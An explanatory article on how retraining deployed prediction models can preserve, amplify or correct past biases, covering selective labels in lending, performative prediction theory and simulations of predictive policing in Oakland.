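# How deployed AI models can entrench the past patterns they learned from

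## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own decisions

Banks, employers, police forces and online platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview, where patrols go and what appears on a screen. Training fits such a model to past cases so that it can predict the outcomes of new ones. Because the world changes, organisations retrain the model from time to time on newer data. By then, the model has influenced many of the newer cases. This cycle, in which a model's decisions change the data that it or its successor later learns from, is called a feedback loop.

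Feedback loops raise a question of fairness because records reflect how people were treated in the past. If a bank's loan officers once turned down most applicants from one part of town, the bank's files hold few repaid loans from there, and a model trained on those files starts with that gap in its data. Retraining may remove the old pattern, preserve it or make it worse, depending on how the loop works.

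### One lender, round by round

A lender might keep a file of past loan applications. For each borrower, the file records income, debts, address and whether they repaid the loan. For applicants whom loan officers rejected, it has the same information except repayment, since they received no loan. The lender trains a model on the borrowers' records. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment, and the lender approves those above a cutoff. Over the next year or two, the approved borrowers repay or default, and the lender adds the results to the file. The newly rejected applicants again have no repayment record. The lender then retrains the model on the enlarged file and applies it to the next batch of applicants.

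Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, follow this sequence with two groups of applicants. Suppose the first model overstates the risk of one group. The lender then approves relatively few of its members, so the next model has little evidence with which to correct the mistake. Some members still get loans, though, and each loan they repay lowers the estimate of the group's risk, so how much of the mistake survives depends on how many are approved. The paper's claim that later models will propagate the bias or even make it worse is therefore a little too strong as a general rule.

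### Outcomes that go unrecorded and outcomes that change

A decision can affect the training data in two ways. In one, the lender records only part of what is true about the applicants, but the decision does not change the applicants themselves. Researchers call this selective labels, meaning that the data include outcomes only for the people or places the decision-maker selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Police records have a similar gap, since officers discover crimes mainly where they patrol.

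*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an example to show how badly this can go. In it, 90 percent of applicants are of one type and 10 percent are of another, and every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from zero to some maximum. It gives applicants of the rare type a score of θ and those of the common type a score of −θ, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more.

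If θ starts anywhere above zero, the common type scores below zero, so the lender approves only the rare type, and all of them repay. Retraining on those loans pushes θ to its maximum, because a higher θ better fits the rare type's repayments. The other 90 percent of applicants now score even lower and still get no loans. If the lender had seen everyone's outcome, the best fit would have been θ = 0, where every applicant scores zero and gets a loan.

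The example is contrived because the model has only one number to adjust and so cannot represent the fact that everybody repays. A more flexible model might or might not avoid this error, since the approved loans contain no evidence about the common type of applicant. But the example proves that retraining on accepted applicants can make a model as wrong as its range allows, even when the decisions don't change the applicants.

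Real lenders can rarely measure how many good borrowers they turn away. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports data from an exception, Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66 percent went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the ordinary way. So the ordinary selection did separate better risks from worse ones, and most of the people Monedo turned away were poor risks. But Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, and at those rates the two figures imply that very roughly a fifth of the rejected would have repaid, if the two samples are comparable. Ordinarily, those people never enter the training data as good borrowers.

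Kozodoi and colleagues then simulated 500 rounds of lending and retraining with artificial applicants whose true outcomes they knew. The model improved as the lender's data grew, but the share of bad loans among those it approved stayed about six percentage points above that of a model trained on all applicants. The lender in the simulation would have had trouble noticing, because a test on previously accepted applicants put the share of bad loans at about 1.4 percent when the share among new applicants was about 21 percent. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty more generally, noting that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. The simulation had no social groups in it, so it can't show whether lending was unequal between them.

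Missing outcomes are sometimes harmless. If the lender bases its decisions only on facts that the model also uses, the accepted applicants are typical of others with the same facts, and some standard methods need no correction. In the simulation, the harm also shrank as the lender accepted a larger share of applicants.

Lenders can guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. *Reject Inference Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others find moderate gains. On Monedo's data, when a model was trained without the rejected applicants, 24 percent of the loans it would approve were bad. Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised that share to 31 percent, while the paper's own, more selective method lowered it to 22 percent, a modest gain.

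In the other channel, the decision changes the people or the outcomes themselves. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the default that seems to confirm it. Some field evidence for this link comes from a South African lending experiment, summarised in IPA's *Identifying Information Asymmetries in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*. Borrowers with high rates had more reason to default because repayment cost them more, and the researchers found little sign that they had never meant to repay.

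A prediction can also lead to a better outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a model predicting lower risk could lead a lender to offer more cheap loans, which some risky-looking borrowers would then repay. In medicine, a prediction may turn out wrong because people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hospitals that respond to a forecast of readmission with preventive care, which prevents the readmission.

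The two channels need different fixes. If outcomes are only missing, a lender can learn them by making some loans it would normally refuse. But if the decision changes the outcome, there may be no single outcome to learn, since the same person might repay a loan at 8 percent interest and default at 25 percent. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that a lender could handle this by predicting default separately for each interest rate, but that it is harder to correct for customers who change their payment habits because they know a model is scoring them.

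Both channels can operate at once. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending in which credit scores also changed after each decision, following a rule the researchers assumed. A lender that retrained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the full-information model than one that cautiously allowed for what rejected applicants might have done. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

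### Five kinds of feedback loop

Decisions can also feed back in settings other than lending, and at more points in the process than these examples show. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops found in 27 papers by the part of the process that the decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
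| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers find a voice assistant unreliable and stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the record shows about the person | A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A firm learns about the skills of only those candidates it hired |
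| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default |

Selective labels belong in the fourth row. The individual, feature and outcome loops change something about the person or the result. The sampling loop is hard to classify because people react to the decision, but the developer notices only that some of them are missing.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on a platform that recommends one item to 1,000 users in two groups, and the effects differed. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined from each group in proportion to its current share. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the individual loop, recommendations raised interest and their absence lowered it, which widened the gap in interest between the groups. In the feature loop, the platform at first underestimated the second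 group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but new clicks reduced that error to about zero.

In the training-data loop, the model started with no information. It soon became accurate for the first group but took a long time to become accurate for the second. The error eventually faded because random noise lifted a few members of the second group above the cutoff, which produced some data about them. In the outcome loop, the model started unbiased and ended with predictions about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

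Pagan and colleagues conclude from this that feedback loops can preserve, reinforce or reduce bias. The simulations are good evidence for that modest claim, which needs only one example of each outcome. They cannot show which outcome is common, because the outcome is largely determined by the rules they assume, such as who replaces a departing user and how far a recommendation moves an opinion.

### When a loop sustains an old difference

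A model can be biased without a feedback loop. If a lender trains it once on unfair files, it will reproduce the unfairness until the lender corrects the files and retrains it. A loop can sustain the bias after its original cause has disappeared. Suppose the prejudiced loan officers retire. New evidence would gradually outweigh the old if the lender could record an outcome for every application, including those it rejected. But if it records outcomes only for approved applicants, the officers' past judgments continue to determine which evidence it collects, even when nobody at the lender still shares their views.

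In an invented example, applicants from North and South repay equally often, so a lender with full information would approve both at the same rate. The earlier loan officers favoured North, and the first model starts with a 20-percentage-point gap in approval rates.

If the gap runs 20, 10, 5, 2.5 over successive rounds of retraining, the loop is self-correcting, because new evidence gradually removes the old difference. A run of 20, 18, 17, 17, 17 shows entrenchment, meaning a past difference keeps shaping decisions after many rounds of retraining, by more than true differences justify. But if applicants from South really did default more often, by enough to justify a gap of 17 points, the same series would show a model settling on the right answer.

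Amplification means that the loop makes a difference larger than it would be without the model's influence. Establishing it therefore requires comparing the observed gap over time with the gap that would have occurred without that influence. A gap that grows from 20 to 24, 27 and 29 has been amplified if it would otherwise have stayed at 20. A gap that shrinks from 20 to 18, 16 and 14 has also been amplified if it would otherwise have shrunk to 15, 10 and 5, even though someone who saw only the lender's own figures would report progress.

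Path dependence means that where a process ends up depends on where it started. Imagine two lenders with the same applicants and the same method. One starts with a gap of 20 points, which grows to 24, 27, 29 and then 30. The other starts with a gap of 5, which shrinks to 3, 1 and then 0, where it stays. The early records determine which result each lender gets. If both lenders had finished at 12, the loop itself would be producing the gap, and the old officers' decisions would not explain it. In practice, slow change makes these two cases hard to tell apart. A 20-point gap that falls by 0.2 points a year will eventually close, but only after a century.

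Exploration means choosing an uncertain option partly to learn about it, even though another option is expected to do better in the short term. A lender explores when it approves some applicants it has little evidence about. Keswani and colleagues propose doing this in every round while capping the expected share of approved applicants who default.

Much of the evidence on feedback loops comes from simulation, so it helps to ask which links in each case researchers observed and which they assumed. At Monedo, the missing outcomes were real, but the 500 rounds of retraining were simulated. It also helps to ask whether the early records still affect the results in the long run or the same gap would have appeared whatever they contained, and what would break the loop. Approving some applicants at random can supply missing outcomes, but it does nothing for a borrower whose interest rate caused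 the default.

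## Performative prediction: retraining a model on data it has changed

When a bank uses a model to charge higher interest to borrowers who look risky, the higher rates affect whether they repay, and the bank then trains its next model on those repayments. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formalized this problem in *Performative Prediction*, and most later theory on the subject builds on their framework. Researchers can use it to work out when repeated retraining settles on a model, which model that is, and whether it depends on the first model.

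### Data that depend on the model

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights a credit score gives to income and debts. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from one fixed distribution and looks for the θ with the lowest average error, or loss, on it. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model is in use. D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once an organisation has deployed θ. The distribution map is the rule that pairs each possible model with its distribution. For a bank, D(θ) would cover who applies for loans, what their records look like and how many repay when the bank uses θ to set interest rates.

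A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data its deployment produces, and the performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data produced by deploying the stable model, in which case retraining on that data returns the same model. A stable model may not be optimal, because stability compares all models on the same data. Another model might have a higher loss on that data but a lower loss on the data its own deployment would produce.

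In this framework, retraining is called repeated risk minimisation. The organisation deploys θ(t), collects data from D(θ(t)), picks the θ(t+1) with the lowest loss on those data, and deploys that. In the basic version, the organisation has unlimited data in each round and ignores data from earlier rounds.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a biased coin flip, which can be read as whether a member of one of two groups repays a loan. If the model had no influence, members of group A would repay with probability 0.5 + μ and members of group B with probability 0.5 − μ. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and predicts 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. These predictions change the true probabilities to 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where ε measures how strongly the predictions affect repayment.

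Retraining picks the θ that matches the latest repayment rates, which gives θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, two banks that start with very different models would update θ as follows.

| Round | First model θ = 0.5 | First model θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.143 |

Both banks approach μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143, because each round multiplies the remaining distance by 0.3. Without feedback, retraining would give 0.1 immediately. The loop therefore amplifies the gap in repayment between the groups from 20 percentage points to about 29. But a bank that began by predicting that nobody in group B would ever repay ends up with the same model as a bank that began by treating the groups alike. If lending worked this way, correcting the early records would not remove any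 of the extra nine points.

The value of μ can still reflect history. For example, group B might repay less often even without the model because earlier lenders kept its members from building up savings. The framework takes μ as given and provides no way to judge whether it is fair.

The same formula applies to loops that shrink a gap. If a low score brings help and ε is −0.3, retraining settles at 0.077 and the gap falls to about 15 points.

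The performatively optimal model in the original example is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25, well above the stable value. It predicts repayment rates of 75 and 25 percent, but the true rates under it are 67.5 and 32.5 percent, so it is off by 7.5 points for each group. The stable model predicts both rates exactly. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, 0.225 compared with about 0.230, because it moves repayment rates further from 50 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

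Group B is worse off as a result, since its repayment rate falls from 35.7 percent under the stable model to 32.5 percent under the optimal one. "Optimal" here means only that the organisation's predictions have the lowest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a grimmer case, in which a hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the model could score very well despite the harm.

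### When retraining settles

The coin example converges because its feedback is weak. The general theorem in *Performative Prediction* makes "weak" precise with three quantities.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are one unit apart, their distributions are at most ε apart in earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other as if both were heaps of earth.
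- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes a little.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A high γ means that the data point firmly to one best model.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best model, where the slope is zero, then moves by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, the difference between any two starting models shrinks with each round of retraining.

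Each condition rules out a particular failure. Without strong convexity, the loss can be a straight line, which puts the best model at one end of the permitted range. In the paper's example, a slightly positive θ produces slightly positive outcomes, for which the best model is θ = −1. That model produces slightly negative outcomes, for which the best model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. Without smoothness, a tiny shift in the data can abruptly change the loss's slope and move the best model a long way.

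The sensitivity condition fails if people's behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose every outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 when it is above. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Abrupt changes like this could happen wherever an organisation acts on a cutoff, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil below a certain score.

Even when data respond smoothly to a model, the response can be too strong for retraining to settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which deploying a model with parameter θ leads to outcomes that average εθ, so each retraining multiplies θ by ε. If ε is above 1, θ grows without limit.

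These counterexamples prove that the guarantee needs every condition, but retraining can still work when one isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using records of 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten recorded characteristics to improve their scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed for large ones. Only one of the values they tried, 0.01, satisfied the theorem's condition, so the condition seems stricter than necessary, at least in this simulation.

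Convergence can also be too slow to help. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) stresses that retraining converges more slowly as the ratio approaches 1. At a ratio of 0.3, the effect of the first model is negligible after five rounds. At 0.98, the effect takes 34 rounds to halve, which is 34 years for a bank that retrains annually. The paper also finds that the same ratio determines whether a model can offer valid margins of error at all.

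### How a starting point can last

The first model can have a permanent effect only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails or the world works in a way that the basic framework doesn't cover.

Several models may be stable. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the average outcome always equals whatever the model predicts. Every model is then stable, so retraining always returns the first one, including any prejudice in it. They compare this to a pupil who hears that she will probably do badly in an exam and stops studying.

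Jumps in behaviour can also produce more than one stable model if they go in the direction of the forecast. Suppose, in a variation on the coin, that the repayment rates differ from one half by 0.05 when θ is below 0.1 and by 0.2 when θ is above it. A bank that starts with θ at 0.09 settles at 0.05, and one that starts at 0.11 settles at 0.2. Valdrighi and colleagues' lender also had two stable models, one that approved everybody and one that approved only the rare type of applicant. Economists have found such multiple equilibria in labour markets, where workers respond to the standard they expect employers to apply.

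Strong feedback can lead to two opposite outcomes even without a jump. If each retraining multiplies θ by ε = 1.5, and θ is confined to the range from −1 to 1, a start at 0.01 reaches 1 after twelve rounds and stays there, while a start at −0.01 ends at −1. An initial difference that an auditor might dismiss as noise determines which limit θ reaches. Urn models of police patrols can lock in early records in a related way.

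The last possibility is that people's past behavior affects how they respond to a new model. The basic framework leaves this out and assumes that the distribution of data depends only on the current model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj let it depend on the previous distribution as well, to account for gradual adaptation. Borrowers, for example, may need years to work out what a new scoring system rewards, and until they do, most of them behave as they did before. A stable outcome then consists of a distribution that no longer changes while the model is in use and a model that is the best fit to that distribution.

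One rule that Brown and colleagues study replaces a fixed fraction of the old distribution in each round with the distribution that the current model would produce on its own. If that fraction is a tenth in the coin example, and both the model and the repayment rates start at the extreme value of 0.5, the model is still at about 0.32 after ten rounds. Without memory, it had reached 0.144 after five. The model still approaches the same 0.143, but the influence of its starting value takes longer to fade. Brown and colleagues' theorems extend the original convergence result to worlds with this kind of memory.

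Entrenchment is permanent only if the effects of earlier predictions don't fade. For example, people who give up on a service may never come back. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models a population in which each group's share rises or falls with the accuracy of the predictions its members receive, much like the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues simulated. If a badly served group leaves altogether, and training counts only accuracy for current users, later rounds have no data that could bring the group back.

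### Retraining towards the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is within a certain distance of the optimal one. This limit grows with the sensitivity ε and with how quickly the loss changes when the data change. Miller and colleagues show that the limit can be too loose to be useful, using an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available.

In one version of their example, θ can range from −10 to 10, every outcome z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better. If the organisation starts at θ = 10, the outcomes are 7.5 and the loss is −25. The best model for those data is θ = 7.5, which would lower the loss to about −28. But when the organisation switches to it, the outcomes fall to about 5.6 and the actual loss is about −14. Each later retraining also lowers the loss on the existing data but raises it after deployment. θ moves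 towards zero, where the loss is zero, higher than for any other model in the range. The example satisfies every condition of the convergence theorem. The limit on the distance between the stable and the optimal model is 15 here, which excludes no model in the range, since all of them are within 10 of the stable model at zero.

The loss function is artificial, and in the coin example the stable model was only slightly worse than the optimal one. Still, an organisation cannot conclude that its model is getting better just because the error falls at every retraining.

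Miller and colleagues propose to minimise performative risk directly, in two stages. First, the organisation deploys a series of randomly chosen models and uses ordinary linear regression to estimate how the data shift in response. It also deploys a neutral model, with θ at zero, to see what the data look like without any influence. Then it uses these estimates to calculate what data any other model would produce, and searches on a computer for the model with the lowest performative risk.

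The search is easy if performative risk has a single valley, because going downhill then always leads to the bottom. Miller and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, there is a single valley whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for convergence. In some families of problems, there is a single valley no matter how strong the feedback is.

On the simulated bank from the earlier paper, the method needed a few thousand samples, while a standard trial-and-error search had not finished after a million. It also reached higher accuracy than retraining. However, the simulation suited the method because its data shift in proportion to θ, as the method assumes. A real bank would also have to use randomly chosen models on real applicants, some of whom would get worse terms than they deserved.

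The target itself is also a problem, because a method that finds the optimal model will make people more predictable if that lowers error. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for whatever the organisation wants to avoid in the population, such as a high average rate of default. In the coin example, μ + εθ is half the gap in repayment between the groups. Penalising its square exactly cancels the reward for predictability and moves the best model from 0.25 back to 0.143. Doubling the penalty moves it to about 0.07. The penalty doesn't change which model ordinary retraining chooses, because the data have already been collected by then and the penalty is the same for every candidate.

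### Stability without limits on how people respond

For years, proofs of convergence assumed that people respond smoothly and, for the most part, weakly. Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop both assumptions in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Their result concerns online algorithms, which choose a new model in each round after seeing the data from earlier rounds. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, it is called a no-regret algorithm. Many standard methods have this property, including common versions of gradient descent.

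Farina and Perdomo prove that if an organisation runs a no-regret algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is very nearly stable, meaning that on average no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture produces. This holds for any distribution map. Similar results hold when several organisations deploy models that affect one another's data, and when the data depends on earlier deployed models as well as the current one.

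In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, suppose the organisation instead fits each model to all the data collected so far, not only the latest round. Suppose also that outcomes are 1 when θ is exactly one half. Starting from 0, the models are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half, which in this case is also the optimum. The mixture of these models is stable, although no single model is. Even where a single stable model exists, finding it can be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues that, once feedback is strong, the task belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

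Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as an explanation of why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. That is true only if "runaway" means that the organisation keeps finding reasons to change its model. In the example with ε = 1.5, the models at 1 and −1 are both stable, so a bank at either end has no reason to retrain, even though a negligible initial difference has grown as large as the range allows. The older theorem guarantees that retraining leads to the same model from every starting point, so past patterns have no lasting effect. The new theorem covers far more situations but doesn't guarantee this.

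### Learning from people while changing them

Banks and job centres also have to train their models on a limited number of people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model will work on a whole population if the people in its training sample have already reacted to earlier predictions. They prove upper limits on the extra error, which rise with the share of the sample that reacted. If people respond strongly enough, these limits grow exponentially with the number of retrainings. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the sample appears to confirm the model even though it is wrong about the rest of the population.

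To illustrate the limits, Rodemann and colleagues used German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and imagined a job centre that assigns training based on each person's predicted risk of staying unemployed. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic changed for 1,816 people, or 3 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3. For comparison, predicting a 50 percent risk for everyone would give an error of 0.69. Nearly all of the 0.3 comes from the 3 percent whose characteristics changed, and only 0.01 comes from the limited sample size.

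A margin of 0.3 is wide on that scale, so the limit would reassure a job centre very little. The records also contain no actual predictions, so the claim that a model caused the changes is an assumption. In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated the assignments and assumed that training always leads to a job. The guarantee became weaker as the job centre helped more people. This illustrates the trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them, but it isn't evidence of how large the effect is in German job centres.

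They advise using the initial model for new people, since it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. This is sound if, as they assume, the first sample was drawn at random from the population. But if a bank's first sample came from prejudiced loan officers, following the advice would entrench their prejudice.

### Can anyone measure D(θ)?

Nearly everything above takes the distribution map as given, but hardly anyone has measured one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the 2026 survey, reports no known work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Doing so would be slow and expensive, might be unethical, and would cover only the models tried. Most experiments therefore take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people react, usually that they adjust their characteristics to get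 a better score. The survey also casts doubt on whether people react to θ itself, since credit applicants see an offer and perhaps hear what happened to their neighbours, but never see the model's weights.

The objection is strongest against using the convergence theorem to certify that retraining is safe, because the sensitivity ε is a bound over all possible pairs of models, and a few deployments cannot establish it. The objection is weaker against the counterexamples, because a single invented case is enough to prove that retraining can converge to the worst model.

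Once a model is stable, its predictions match the outcomes whether or not it influences them, so more data of the same kind can't reveal its influence. Suppose the bank in the coin example has settled at 0.143. It sees repayment rates of 64.3 and 35.7 percent, exactly as its model predicted. Those rates fit two explanations equally well: μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, where the model causes part of the gap, or μ = 0.143 and ε = 0, where it causes none.

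Comparing data collected under two different models gives an estimate of ε, which measures how much the data change when the model changes. In the first rounds of the example, the bank moved from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.25, and half the repayment gap fell from 0.25 to 0.175. Dividing the second change by the first gives ε = 0.3. This calculation works only if nothing else changed between the rounds and borrowers had finished adjusting to each model. A recession in the second year would make the estimate unreliable. Deploying both models at the same time, to randomly chosen applicants, would keep the recession from distorting the comparison.

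Partial measurements are more feasible where a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, because researchers then need to know only how the outcome varies with the prediction for people with the same characteristics. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools as evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the score below which pupils qualify for extra help. Such a jump would violate the smoothness that the original theorem requires. But the schools learn from it only about pupils near one cutoff under one model, which is a small part of D(θ). To find out how much of a 29-point gap its own model is causing, a bank would have to deliberately lend to some applicants on different terms and wait for the loans to fall due.

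## Oakland: simulated patrols that follow their own records

Police records are incomplete in much the same way as a lender's files. Researchers distinguish discovered incidents, which officers record because they were present, from reported incidents, which residents tell them about. Drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so police record it mostly where they are looking for it. Predictive policing software uses such records to forecast where crime will occur, and departments send patrols there. If those patrols discover crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, each forecast affects the data used for the next.

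In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this loop with real drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They simulated the patrols and the extra crimes that the patrols discovered.

### The aftershock formula

They used the algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it in Los Angeles and Kent. As Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, explains, the algorithm divides a city into small squares, 150 metres on a side in the Oakland study, and calculates a crime rate for each:

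λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted number of crimes per day in the square at time t, and μ is the square's constant background rate. The sum covers every earlier crime recorded there, at times tᵢ. (μ and θ had different meanings in the coin example.) Each crime initially raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω, much as aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake. In total, the model predicts that each crime will lead directly to θ more. With invented values of θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a burglary adds 0.03 predicted crimes per day right away and about half as much a week later.

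The software estimates these numbers from past records and flags the squares with the highest rates for the next day. PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. But both parts of the formula depend on what police recorded, so a square where nobody looks for drug crime will get a low forecast however much of it there is.

### Two maps of drug crime

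Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each square by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

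Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly picked places that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups.

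These forecasts involved no feedback, because no patrols had acted on them. They show only that the algorithm would have reproduced the old pattern.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent more crimes to the data wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and used that data for later forecasts. They divided the predicted crime rate in flagged squares by the rate in other squares, and compared this ratio with a baseline from the simulation without the extra crimes. The ratio rose above the baseline, and the forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the flagged squares. The rise above the baseline is evidence that feedback amplified the difference in the forecasts.

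The simulation is weaker evidence about patrols. If a department patrols a fixed number of squares, a higher forecast for a square already on the list does not change where officers go. The 20 percent increase was also an assumption, and it limits the feedback loop, because even a square flagged every day would have only a fifth more crimes in the data than police had actually recorded there.

### Objections and replies

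PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, its spokesman MacDonald explained that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, which is close to Lum and Isaac's own argument.

Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent comparison. She added that the argument applies to any police records that cover a city unevenly, and that the US National Institute of Justice had asked entrants in a forecasting contest to predict drug crime. Isaac later pointed to emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. These replies justify drug crime as a test case, but they don't show that the numbers apply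 to other crimes. Victims report many burglaries, so a 200-fold gap in recorded burglaries between neighbourhoods with similar true burglary rates would be surprising.

A second objection is that the estimates count drug users where they live, but people also use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG cites research that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or at parties and nightclubs, and notes that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. This answer is only partial, because parties and nightclubs are not evenly spread either, but people would have to travel a great deal to account for a 200-fold gap. The feedback result does not depend on where people use drugs, because it compares two sets of forecasts, though it does depend on patrols finding extra crime.

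Developers dispute that assumption too. They expect patrols to deter crime, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). Recorded crime in flagged squares might then fall, and the loop would correct itself. In a trial in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots, and police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. An extra 20 percent of discovered crime looks too high for patrols like those, but it is more plausible for drug possession, which officers can find by searching people.

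### An urn that remembers every incident

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out where the loop eventually leads, which a one-year simulation can't show. It uses a simplified city with one officer and two areas, A and B. The model is an urn that starts with one ball for each past incident, n_A labelled A and n_B labelled B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area on its label. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and each discovery adds another ball with that area's label. An area's share of the balls is therefore both its share of recorded crime and its chance of a patrol.

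Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, and A has a share p of the N balls. The next new ball is an A with probability p, so A's expected share after it is (pN + p)/(N + 1), which equals p. The expected share therefore stays at p however many balls are added. The two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 on record. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would still get an expected 62 percent of patrols indefinitely, instead of the correct 50 percent.

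The actual share moves around before settling at a value drawn at random from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), whose density at x is proportional to x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1). This is because the probability of any sequence of new balls depends only on how many there are of each kind, not on their order. For example, the probability of adding an A and then a B is n_A × n_B / (N(N + 1)), the same as that of adding a B and then an A. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that the balls then arrive as if A's share had been drawn at random once, at the start, and stayed fixed.

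With 609 and 379 balls, the standard deviation of that draw is about 1.5 percentage points, so nearly every run ends between 58 and 65 percent. With 6 and 4 balls, it is about 15 points. With one ball each, all splits are equally likely, so two identical areas with identical records can end up with very different policing because of a few early discoveries.

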